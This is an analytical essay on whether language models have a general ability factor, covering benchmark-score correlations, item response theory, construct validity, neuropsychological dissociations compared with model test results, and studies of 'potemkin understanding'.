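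Ilić and Gignac also mention evidence of general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, which came from testing the animals. A *g* score locates an individual within a particular group that took a particular set of tests, so these results don't rank deer against people. To apply the idea to language models, we would first have to find out whether their scores correlate, and then whether they do so for any of the reasons that people's might.

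## Correlations between benchmark scores of language models

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too, and the correlations are stronger than those between people's test scores. The models may have a general intelligence, but their scores could also correlate for reasons that hardly apply to people, such as companies releasing better models every year.

### A general factor in 591 models

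Ilić and Gignac treated language models as if they were people taking a battery of mental tests. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies, so they cut the sample to 591 fairly distinct models. Their 12 tests included school mathematics problems, questions about law, medicine and history, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene. In one item, a woman is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and the correct continuation is that she gets it wet and it runs off again.

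All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

Better measurement explains some of the difference. Long tests are more reliable than short ones, and a model can answer ten thousand questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The narrow choice of tests probably contributes too. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor. People's scores on just the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60.

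The finer structure was much less clear. Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to fall into four groups that psychologists recognise in people: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Their model of those groups produced negative variances, which are impossible. They then tried other arrangements and settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. This model fits reasonably well, but they chose it after seeing the data, so it needs testing on a new sample.

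They call the main factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it is intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a model has already learned. Krakauer writes that they decided in favour of achievement, but in the paper they call the matter unclear. These tests do seem to leave it unclear, because tests of fluid ability would best distinguish intelligence from achievement, and two of the three fluid ability tests in this battery consisted of school mathematics problems.

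### A first component that may be shrinking

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Developers report different benchmarks, so 58% of the cells in his table are empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects
- GSM8K, school word problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
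- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, science questions at PhD level

The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance across these five tests. Its weights were nearly equal, so a model's score on it is close to the model's average test score after rescaling. As with *g* in people, the 90% measures how scores vary together, not how much the models can do, so nineteen models that could do only these five tests might produce the same figure.

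He then dropped GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models with complete scores, and analysed four periods separately:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. The first component was 15 times as large as the second in 2023–24, but only 1.8 times as large in the last period. Krakauer suggests that, with these models, the ability to search deeply for a solution and the ability to recall a wide range of facts stopped improving together.

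However, the last row is based on only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore consistent with a general factor that has collapsed or one that has hardly changed. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test the result with so few models.

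The earlier part of the decline has slightly better support. On all five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% in 2023–24 to 77% in the middle of 2024, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to developers taking different technical approaches. It could also have happened without any change in how the abilities relate to one another. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 because both depend on one shared ability. If the models' spread in that ability halves and everything else stays the same, the correlation drops to

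$$\frac{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

With five such benchmarks, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance, down from 92%. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the later models' scores had less room to differ.

To check how many factors were real, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and measured how large the components were by chance. In all seven analyses where he could run this test, the first component was larger than chance would explain, but the second was not. His data therefore support one general factor up to September 2024 and leave open what happened afterwards.

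Krakauer gives more importance to a change in what the factor measures. Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the sample rotates the weights of the first component by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer thinks this reflects a new kind of general ability, in which models leave routine procedures to tools such as code interpreters. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights are almost the same. The sample is also small enough that one model can visibly change the weights. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set rotates them by 5.6 degrees.

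### Trade-offs that follow from the arithmetic

After removing the first component, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs in which a model gets better at one kind of task at the expense of another.

The average doesn't support this conclusion. Because the weights are nearly equal, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Whatever is left has to add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If $n$ benchmarks have leftovers of similar size, their average correlation must be about

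$$-\frac{1}{n-1} = -\frac{1}{4} = -0.25$$

We would therefore expect a figure close to −0.24 even if getting better at one task never made a model worse at any other.

After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. This suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work differ somewhat even apart from the general factor. But a model that is relatively good at one need not have become worse at the other, and may still be better at it than most other models.

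### Reasons for scores to rise together

Models improve over time, and this alone can produce a large general factor. For example, suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. If the average on both rises from 40 to 60 to 80 over three years, the benchmarks will correlate at about 0.91 when we pool all the models. The first principal component of five such benchmarks would explain 93% of the variance, slightly more than Krakauer found.

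He controlled for release date by calculating the score it would predict for each model and analysing the differences from that prediction. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing its effect lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so improvement in later models can't fully explain the general factor. Still, models released in the same week can differ enormously in size and amount of training.

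Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined size in a much larger sample, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64, but fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicted. If all the pairs had correlated equally, the first component's share of the variance would have fallen from about 66% to 51%.

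Correcting for model size is hard to interpret. Size might help a model with many unrelated things, such as memorising more facts and more programming tricks, and the correction would then remove correlations that don't reflect a general ability. But size might also give a model a general ability that improves its performance on every test, in which case correcting for size removes some of the ability we are trying to detect.

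Models also learn from much of the same text. A developer who collects more of it and filters it better may improve a model's knowledge of both law and medicine, even if knowing one doesn't help with the other. The shared text would then work like the shared elements in Thomson's theory. In the sample that Ilić and Gignac used, scores on questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on health and medicine. A correlation that high would be very surprising among university graduates, who have to choose what to study, but a developer can train a model on all of these subjects.

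Developers also train with well-known benchmarks in mind, and Krakauer notes that the people who write new benchmarks respond to what models can already do. If some companies put more effort than others into training for the whole set of benchmarks, part of the general factor will measure that effort. Kearns adds that a company may release only the models that did well in its own tests, which could distort the correlations in either direction. For example, if a company requires a high total score, it will release a model that is weak at mathematics only if the model is strong at something else, and this weakens the correlations.

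The battery can also omit abilities on which models would differ greatly, and it cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a study of models like them could find a very large general factor without revealing that gap.

### Predicting results with one score

A score that predicts how well a new model will do on other tests is useful whatever causes the correlations, so someone who only wants that prediction might reasonably ignore all of this. This is probably the best defence of one-number measures, and there is now good evidence for a version of it.

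The usual method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. It estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model, together with a difficulty $\delta$ and a discrimination $\alpha$ for each question. The probability that the model answers correctly is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \delta)}}$$

If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher and $\alpha$ is 1, the chance is 88%. A larger $\alpha$ makes the probability rise more steeply with ability, so the question separates strong models from weak ones more sharply.

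The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely quoted measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and each model a capability, using the values that best fit all the known scores. An old model and a new one often have no benchmarks in common, but the index can still place them on one scale if each shares some benchmarks with models released in between. A point on a nearly saturated benchmark can also count differently from a point on a hard one.

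The formula gives each model a single capability number, and would do so even if mathematics and programming were completely unrelated. The existence of the index is therefore no evidence of a single ability. To find out whether one number is enough, we have to check how well it predicts scores and whether more numbers would predict them better.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) gave 65 language models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so every model has a result for every question. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. They then fitted their statistical model to 55 of the language models and used it to predict the results of the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits.

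For each of the ten models, a program chose questions one at a time, based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, it could predict the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points. It would be hard to predict so much from 16 questions if the tasks had little in common.

Krumdick and colleagues also compared a version that used one ability with one that used a general ability and two others. The two did about equally well after 16 questions, but after 128, the version with several abilities had a smaller error on every task. So a single number is a good summary when we know very little about a model, but using only that number loses information once we know more.

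The predicted tasks were new only to the ten models. The other 55 had already taken them, so the program had data on how hard each question was and which abilities went with success on it. It could therefore predict a new model's performance on a familiar test, but not any model's performance on a test that no model had taken. Krumdick and colleagues used mostly short tasks with definite answers, and they warn that long projects may need abilities that their questions don't measure. They left reasoning models out of the main study. In a small check on 16 tasks, turning on reasoning in one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not noticeably worsen the predictions.

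The cause of the correlations also matters more to prediction than the defence suggests. If mathematics and programming scores rise together because most developers work on both, one score will predict the other for the next model from such a developer, but not for a model from a developer who spends the whole budget on mathematics. If both scores depend on one ability, the prediction should hold in either case. The results therefore support the evidential claim for models and tasks much like those already tested, and support it less strongly for new kinds of model or task.

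### What a mathematics test should correlate with

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Kearns explains that this requires different tests of the same ability to agree (*convergent validity*), and to agree more with one another than with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If a model's score on one mathematics benchmark predicts its history score as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics benchmark, we have little reason to talk about a separate mathematical ability.

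Some of Ilić and Gignac's results meet neither condition. They took two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test and counted one as reasoning and the other as mathematical knowledge. The two sets correlated at 0.35, the lowest figure in their table, while the reasoning set correlated at 0.62 with European history. Luck had a large influence on both sets of scores, since the models averaged 33% and 31% and random guessing would have earned about 25%. The correlations therefore probably don't mean that arithmetic is closer to European history than to other arithmetic, but they do show that a test's name is a poor guide to what its scores measure.

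Kearns tried to meet these conditions by separating abilities from model size. When he analysed the unadjusted percentage scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. He then built a statistical model that included each language model's size and adjusted the scores for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. This gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%. He takes this as a sign that the first factor was a proxy for size.

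Kearns's own results point to a different explanation. When he adjusted the scores but left size out, he got almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up because he changed the scale of the scores. On a percentage scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 89% to 99%, while the adjusted scale treats the second improvement as much larger. How general the main factor looks therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Kearns also found that his model predicted results on left-out puzzles with a smaller average error than principal components did, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.64$).

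In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied how 1,000 models answered the 14,042 questions in the MMLU benchmark. They argue that the total score mainly measures recall of facts. About 78% of the questions are on subjects outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the total follows scores on those subjects most closely.

Paquin and Jain estimate that ability in the scientific subjects correlates at 0.965 with ability in the rest. The two are barely distinguishable, but the difference can still matter to a buyer because the best models are close together. Someone who used the total score to choose the best 50 models for scientific work would miss about 11 of the 50 that score highest on the science questions alone.

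The stronger claim about recall is less secure. It relies on treating scientific questions as tests of reasoning and the others as tests of memory, but Paquin and Jain admit that college biology requires a lot of recall and that formal logic, which MMLU places outside the sciences, requires inference. They also tried to explain why some questions are harder using nine features of the wording, such as how many names a question contains, but these explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Better evidence comes from an earlier finding they cite, that asking models to reason step by step greatly improved their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, but did not improve their scores on MMLU and sometimes lowered them. This suggests that MMLU probably doesn't require much step-by-step reasoning.

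The number of models in these studies can also make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. Paquin and Jain used 1,000 models, but these represent only 50 combinations of model family and size, because developers often adapt the same few models. Hundreds of closely related models provide less evidence about how abilities go together than the same number of independently built systems would.

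Better tests and samples would help to decide between the explanations. If the general factor is mainly achievement, correlations should become weaker on tasks unlike anything in the training data. If models have several abilities that developers have improved together, scores on different mathematics tests should still correlate among models matched for size, date and training, but they should correlate less with scores on history tests. If there is one underlying ability, scores on very different tests should remain strongly correlated even among matched models.

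An experiment could go further than Kearns's method, which he cautions can't establish causes. A developer could copy a model, give one copy extra training in mathematics, and test both on mathematics, programming and history. The copies would have the same size and earlier training, so those factors couldn't explain a difference in their scores. If only the mathematics score rose, that would count against a single ability behind all three. If the other scores rose too, there might be a single ability behind them, or mathematics might help the other abilities develop, as in the mutualism model of human intelligence.

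## Patients and models in whom fluency and other abilities come apart

The health of a person's left kidney correlates closely with the health of the right one, because the same diet and diseases affect both. The correlation doesn't show whether the kidneys depend on each other, but when a surgeon removes one, the other keeps working. Psychologists look for similar cases among mental abilities, where one is impaired and another is intact, usually in people with brain damage or unusual development. Researchers have begun to look for them in language models too.

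### Single and double dissociation

In a *dissociation*, one ability is intact while another that usually accompanies it is impaired or missing. *I can't count, but I can beat you playing cards* describes a man with autoimmune encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. He could say which of two numbers was larger and order cards by their number of dots, but he struggled to calculate and made errors such as giving 25 for 205.

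The patient may do worse at calculating than at understanding numbers simply because calculation is harder. If the illness weakened one ability that both tasks need, what remained might be enough for the easy task but not the hard one, just as a man with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that understanding numbers and calculating with them are separate abilities.

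A *double dissociation* deals with this problem by adding a second patient with the opposite pattern. Suppose that scores on two tests, $a$ and $b$, both depend on a single resource $R$, and that having more of it never lowers either score. If patient 1 beats patient 2 on the first test, patient 1 must have more of the resource and should do at least as well on the second:

$$a_1 > a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 > R_2 \;\Rightarrow\; b_1 \geq b_2$$

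If patient 1 is better at the first task and patient 2 is better at the second, a single resource can't explain both results, however strongly the two abilities correlate in everyone else. Neither patient dominates the other, which is a familiar result when comparing two systems. Ordinary people's scores often cross in this way through luck or practice, so psychologists look for gaps too large for either to explain.

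However, a double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate part for each ability. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that had learned to read. Damage in one place mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage in another mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, although the same network processed both.

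### Calculating and reasoning with little language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke. In its most severe form, global aphasia, a person can barely speak, understand speech, read or write. If reasoning depended on having language available, people with severe aphasia would reason badly.

In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe problems with grammar. The men performed at about chance level when working out who did what to whom in sentences such as "The lion chased the man". Yet they could solve subtractions, where order also matters (12 − 5 differs from 5 − 12), and expressions with brackets. In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal found that a man with severe aphasia could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs.

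In most people with aphasia, language and number skills are less clearly separate. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports a strong relationship between language and exact number skills after a stroke. In a trial of number games for people with aphasia, *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, four participants did well on nearly all number tasks before training, while two were severely impaired. Others could convert between digits and number words but counted poorly.

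These findings are compatible with Varley's. A stroke may often damage two abilities that depend on neighboring parts of the brain. Even if 99 people in 100 lost both grammar and calculation, the one who lost only grammar would show that an adult can calculate without it. There is also some evidence that number problems in aphasia are not merely language problems. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a comparison of 14 people with logopenic aphasia, a progressive disorder that makes it hard to find words, and 28 healthy people. The patients were worst at calculation, and they still did worse than the healthy people with numbers overall after the researchers controlled for language.

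Reasoning may depend on language more than calculation does. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005) gave stroke patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires discovering a hidden rule for sorting cards. Patients with more impaired language tended to do worse. Healthy people also did worse when they had to repeat a word aloud during the test, which suggests that many people talk themselves through such problems. Language can be useful for reasoning even if some people manage without it.

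### Williams syndrome

People with aphasia can show that reasoning survives the loss of language. To find out whether fluent language guarantees other abilities, we need to look at people who speak well but have serious difficulties with them.

The best-known candidates are people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which about 25 genes are missing from one copy of chromosome 7. In the 1980s and 1990s, Ursula Bellugi and colleagues described people with the syndrome who were sociable and talkative but very poor at drawing and at copying patterns with coloured blocks. One teenager with an IQ of 49 vividly described an elephant, but her drawing of one was unrecognisable.

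Later research found a smaller contrast. Bellugi had compared people with Williams syndrome to people with Down syndrome, who tend to have particular trouble with language, and this made the Williams group's language look especially good. Jon Brock's 2007 review, *Language Abilities in Williams Syndrome*, concluded that their grammar is about as good as expected for their general mental age, though they understand more words than expected. They also have trouble with spatial words. Their speech is better than their spatial ability mostly because their spatial ability is so low.

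The pattern also changes with age. Sarah Paterson and colleagues (1999) found that toddlers with Williams syndrome were as far behind in vocabulary as toddlers with Down syndrome, even though adults with Williams syndrome do much better than adults with Down syndrome. On number tasks, the Williams group did better than the Down syndrome group as toddlers but worse as adults. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people with Williams syndrome are born with an intact language faculty and a broken spatial one. An adult can be much better at one ability than another because the two developed differently, rather than because they were always independent.

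### The case from brain imaging

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson combine evidence from patients and brain scans in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024). Researchers first locate a person's language network by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. They then scan those areas while the person does other tasks. The areas respond strongly to reading and listening, but very little to arithmetic, logic puzzles or working out what someone else believes, which use other networks.

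This method is better than averaging many people's brains, because the exact position of the language network varies from person to person. But most of the scans were of adults who had already learned to speak and reason. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf people in Nicaragua who had created a new sign language. Signers from the first generation, then in their twenties, were worse than younger signers at predicting where a person would look for an object that had been moved without his knowledge. They improved after they learned more signs for thinking and knowing. Language may therefore help people acquire an ability that they can later exercise without it.

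Another objection concerns the meaning of "language". Noam Chomsky has long argued that language, by which he means an internal system for combining concepts, is chiefly an instrument of thought. His defenders can say that brain areas selected for their response to written or spoken sentences may not include that system. Fedorenko and colleagues have good evidence about the network that handles words and sentences, but less about a language of thought that never has to produce them.

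### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied these findings to machines in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in January 2023. They distinguished *formal* linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional* competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people, abilities that draw on networks outside the language network in the human brain.

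They judged that the models of the time were close to people in formal competence but patchy in functional competence. They also expected that learning to predict words wouldn't be enough by itself to produce functional competence, and that developers would need specialised training or separate components.

The verdict on functional competence is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra solves extremely hard mathematics problems, which takes far more than the ability to write grammatical sentences. The forecast about training has proved more accurate, since developers gave models extra training in reasoning and connected them to tools such as code interpreters. The distinction is still useful. Astra can presumably describe an office procedure in faultless English, but it did poorly on the test of office workflows. Someone who judged it by its prose alone could not predict either that result or its success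 in mathematics.

### Three tests for patients, given to ten models

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use on people for language models, and called the result NeuroCognition. They gave it to ten models, including GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Eleven people, aged 18 to 29, took two of the tests, and nine people took a text version of the third.

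*Raven's matrices* are puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing last pattern in a grid of nine. The text version replaces the shapes with strings of characters. In one puzzle, the missing string needed five lower-case vowels and four capitals. GPT-5 answered "aeiOuEsTH", which has the right number of capitals but only four lower-case vowels.

The *spatial working memory* test hides a token in one of several boxes. When the player finds it, another appears in a box that hasn't yet held one. A good player doesn't reopen boxes that must be empty. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, with 24 finds needed in all. The score is

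$$S = \frac{\text{tokens found}}{\text{tokens required}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{avoidable errors}}{\text{valid guesses}}\right)$$

The third test is the card sorting test that Baldo used. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the player needed, so even a perfect reasoner will usually score below 1, because finding the rule usually takes some wrong guesses.

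Models don't carry memories from one turn to the next unless the earlier turns are in front of them, so Haznitrama and colleagues showed them the full history of their moves. People played both with and without it. Here are results for GPT-5 and for people who could see the history, where the test had one:

| Test | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices, text, multiple choice | 0.430 | 0.540 |
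| Raven's matrices, images | 0.814 | 0.279 |
| Box search, hard, text | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| Box search, hard, images | 0.957 | 0.631 |
| Box search, hard, images and text | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| Card sorting, hard, text | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Card sorting, hard, images | 0.813 | 0.794 |

(The human score for the image matrices comes from an earlier study. GPT-5's is the average of its results on seven types of puzzle.)

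GPT-5 does better than people on the matrices when they are presented as text, and much worse when they are presented as pictures. No single resource could produce this reversal. The second resource could be visual perception, though, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks some kind of reasoning. If GPT-5 misreads the shapes, its score is little evidence of whether it could have found the rule.

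The box search shows more clearly what went wrong. With images alone, GPT-5 still found all 24 tokens, but it made about 38 avoidable errors per game. On average, 13 of these were attempts to open a box where there was none. When the images came with a text description of the feedback, GPT-5 made fewer than one error per game.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people and models fail at different parts of the same task. For people, the hard part is remembering. Their average score on the box search rose from 0.900 to 0.981 when they could see the history, and they all blamed their mistakes on forgetting which boxes they had opened. Models make mistakes even though they have the history, so the researchers think the hard part for models is manipulating information they already have.

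That explanation is convincing for people, but less so for the best models. Searching the boxes in text requires much the same updating and planning, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 1.000 on the hard version. If they couldn't manipulate the information, they should have failed there too. The explanation fits weaker models better. Z.ai's GLM 4.5V scored only 0.536 on the hard text version, well below people who had to rely on memory.

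The large improvement from adding text was also atypical. Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 0.005 to 0.265 on the hard box search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.622 to 0.480. Scores could vary widely between runs. On the easy image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been almost useless as a measure of its ability.

In card sorting, weaker models often found the right rule and then stopped following it, or went back to a rule that the feedback had already ruled out. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did as well as people on the hard text version, scoring 0.825, but scored 0.077 with images, a weakness that testing only in text would not have revealed.

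Extra help did not reliably close the gaps either. Hints about the kinds of pattern in the matrices had no significant effect. Automatic notes helped somewhat with card sorting, though the clearest improvement narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.052$). In four models, turning off step-by-step reasoning improved scores on the multiple-choice matrices presented as text.

The tests are also relevant to the general factor in benchmark scores, which accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models in the same paper. Average NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with scores on ordinary benchmarks, but image-matrix scores correlated at only 0.09. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on ten models. Still, the image matrices may measure an ability that a large general factor can fail to capture.

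GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also had trouble with roughly the same versions of the tests as people did, while the other eight models showed no such agreement or the reverse. If this agreement continues in newer models, which the study doesn't include, human difficulty may become a better guide to where a model will fail.

### Verdicts on news outlets

A different difficulty arises when a person and a model both succeed. Critics of the argument from range often say that similar behaviour can hide different processes, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues support this with an experiment on judging the news.

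In that experiment, Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable (*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, 2025). They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets by written standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable, depending on the model. They were less accurate about reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 35%, and this error was most common for right-leaning outlets.

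The models did almost as well when they saw only an outlet's web address as when they had its homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. This suggests that the models relied largely on what they had learned about each outlet in training.

For a closer comparison with people, Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian volunteers and a group of agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked disclosure of the site's owners highly, which people rarely cared about. People paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing.

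The agreement that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite was between the models and the professional raters, not the volunteers. Of the outlets that the volunteers called reliable, the agents called 77% unreliable. The volunteers did no better than chance by NewsGuard's standard. This part of the study covered only 27 outlets, so the percentages are rough.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, whereas models answered with confidence. The main results don't establish this, because everyone had to give a final verdict of reliable or unreliable and couldn't withhold judgement.

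Loru and colleagues call the danger *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility takes the place of verification. The term is useful because this plainly happens, for example when a reader accepts a confident summary that nobody has checked. But the experiment doesn't illustrate it well. The volunteers relied more than the agents on how well a site was written, while the agents looked at who owned it, as a professional fact-checker would. And recognising an outlet by name isn't obviously a bad method, since a well-informed person could say, without opening either site, that the BBC is more reliable than one she knows for inventing stories.

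An article in Scientific American reports a similar experiment with headlines. Even when models agreed with people, their justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts and earlier events. But a justification does not necessarily show how a model or a person reached the verdict. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still treats how language models arrive at judgements as an open problem.

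A more direct test would put invented stories on a copy of a respected outlet's homepage and sound reporting on a copy of a disreputable one. If a model's judgments depended on the outlet's name and not on the stories, the model would be recalling a reputation instead of assessing the text. Giving people the same pages would show how often they also judge by reputation.

### Defining a concept and using it

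*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. We would expect a person who could explain the scheme to be able to write a poem that follows it.

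They use such cases to question whether exams made for people are valid for machines. An exam can test people's understanding of a concept without covering every use of it, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a boy thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven, he will get all his haikus wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

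To make this exact, let $f^*(x)$ be the correct answer to whether $x$ is a valid use of the concept, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of all the ways in which people interpret it. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

In other words, any person who answers all of $S$ correctly has understood the concept. This is guaranteed only for people, because a model may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. It could then answer all of $S$ correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the story about Prince Potemkin.

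To measure it, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts each model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing.

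Guessing would get half of the classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing count as 1. The score of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the classifications wrong, which is still a lot for a concept they had just defined. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, was hardly better at classifying than the others, at 0.47, and tied for the worst result on editing, at 0.52.

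The main weakness is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a person who understood the concept would not fail in the ways they examined, and the bad rhyme supports them. But plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a story. For the psychology questions, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a careful reader might disagree with some of the labels. Without scores from people who gave correct definitions, we can't tell how much of the 27% is peculiar to machines.

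The results are also a single dissociation. Definitions are in every textbook, and applying them to a new case is usually harder, so a model with one modest ability might be able to define a concept but not apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding. This stricter requirement made only a modest difference to how well models did on ten further examples.

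They also devised two automatic checks, and added the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI. The first check measures *incoherence*. A model produces an example of a concept, or something that is not one, and later has to say which it was. In the second, a model that has answered an exam question correctly writes related questions, answers them and then grades its own answers. For instance, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong. In both checks, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing:

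| Model | Incoherence | Failure on related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Average of all nine models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Across all nine models, these two measures correlate at about −0.5. GPT-4o, for example, is much worse than o3-mini on the first and better on the second. If both measured a lack of understanding, we would expect the models that did badly on one to do badly on the other.

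Mancoridis and colleagues describe the second measure as a lower bound, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also fail to notice its own mistakes. But they count every time a model disagrees with itself as a misunderstanding. Someone who makes a slip in a sum and catches it on rereading also disagrees with herself, and we'd normally take that as a sign that she understands, so the measure could be too high as well as too low.

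All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a model like Astra. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates, and it is another reason to infer less from a model's exam results than from a student's.

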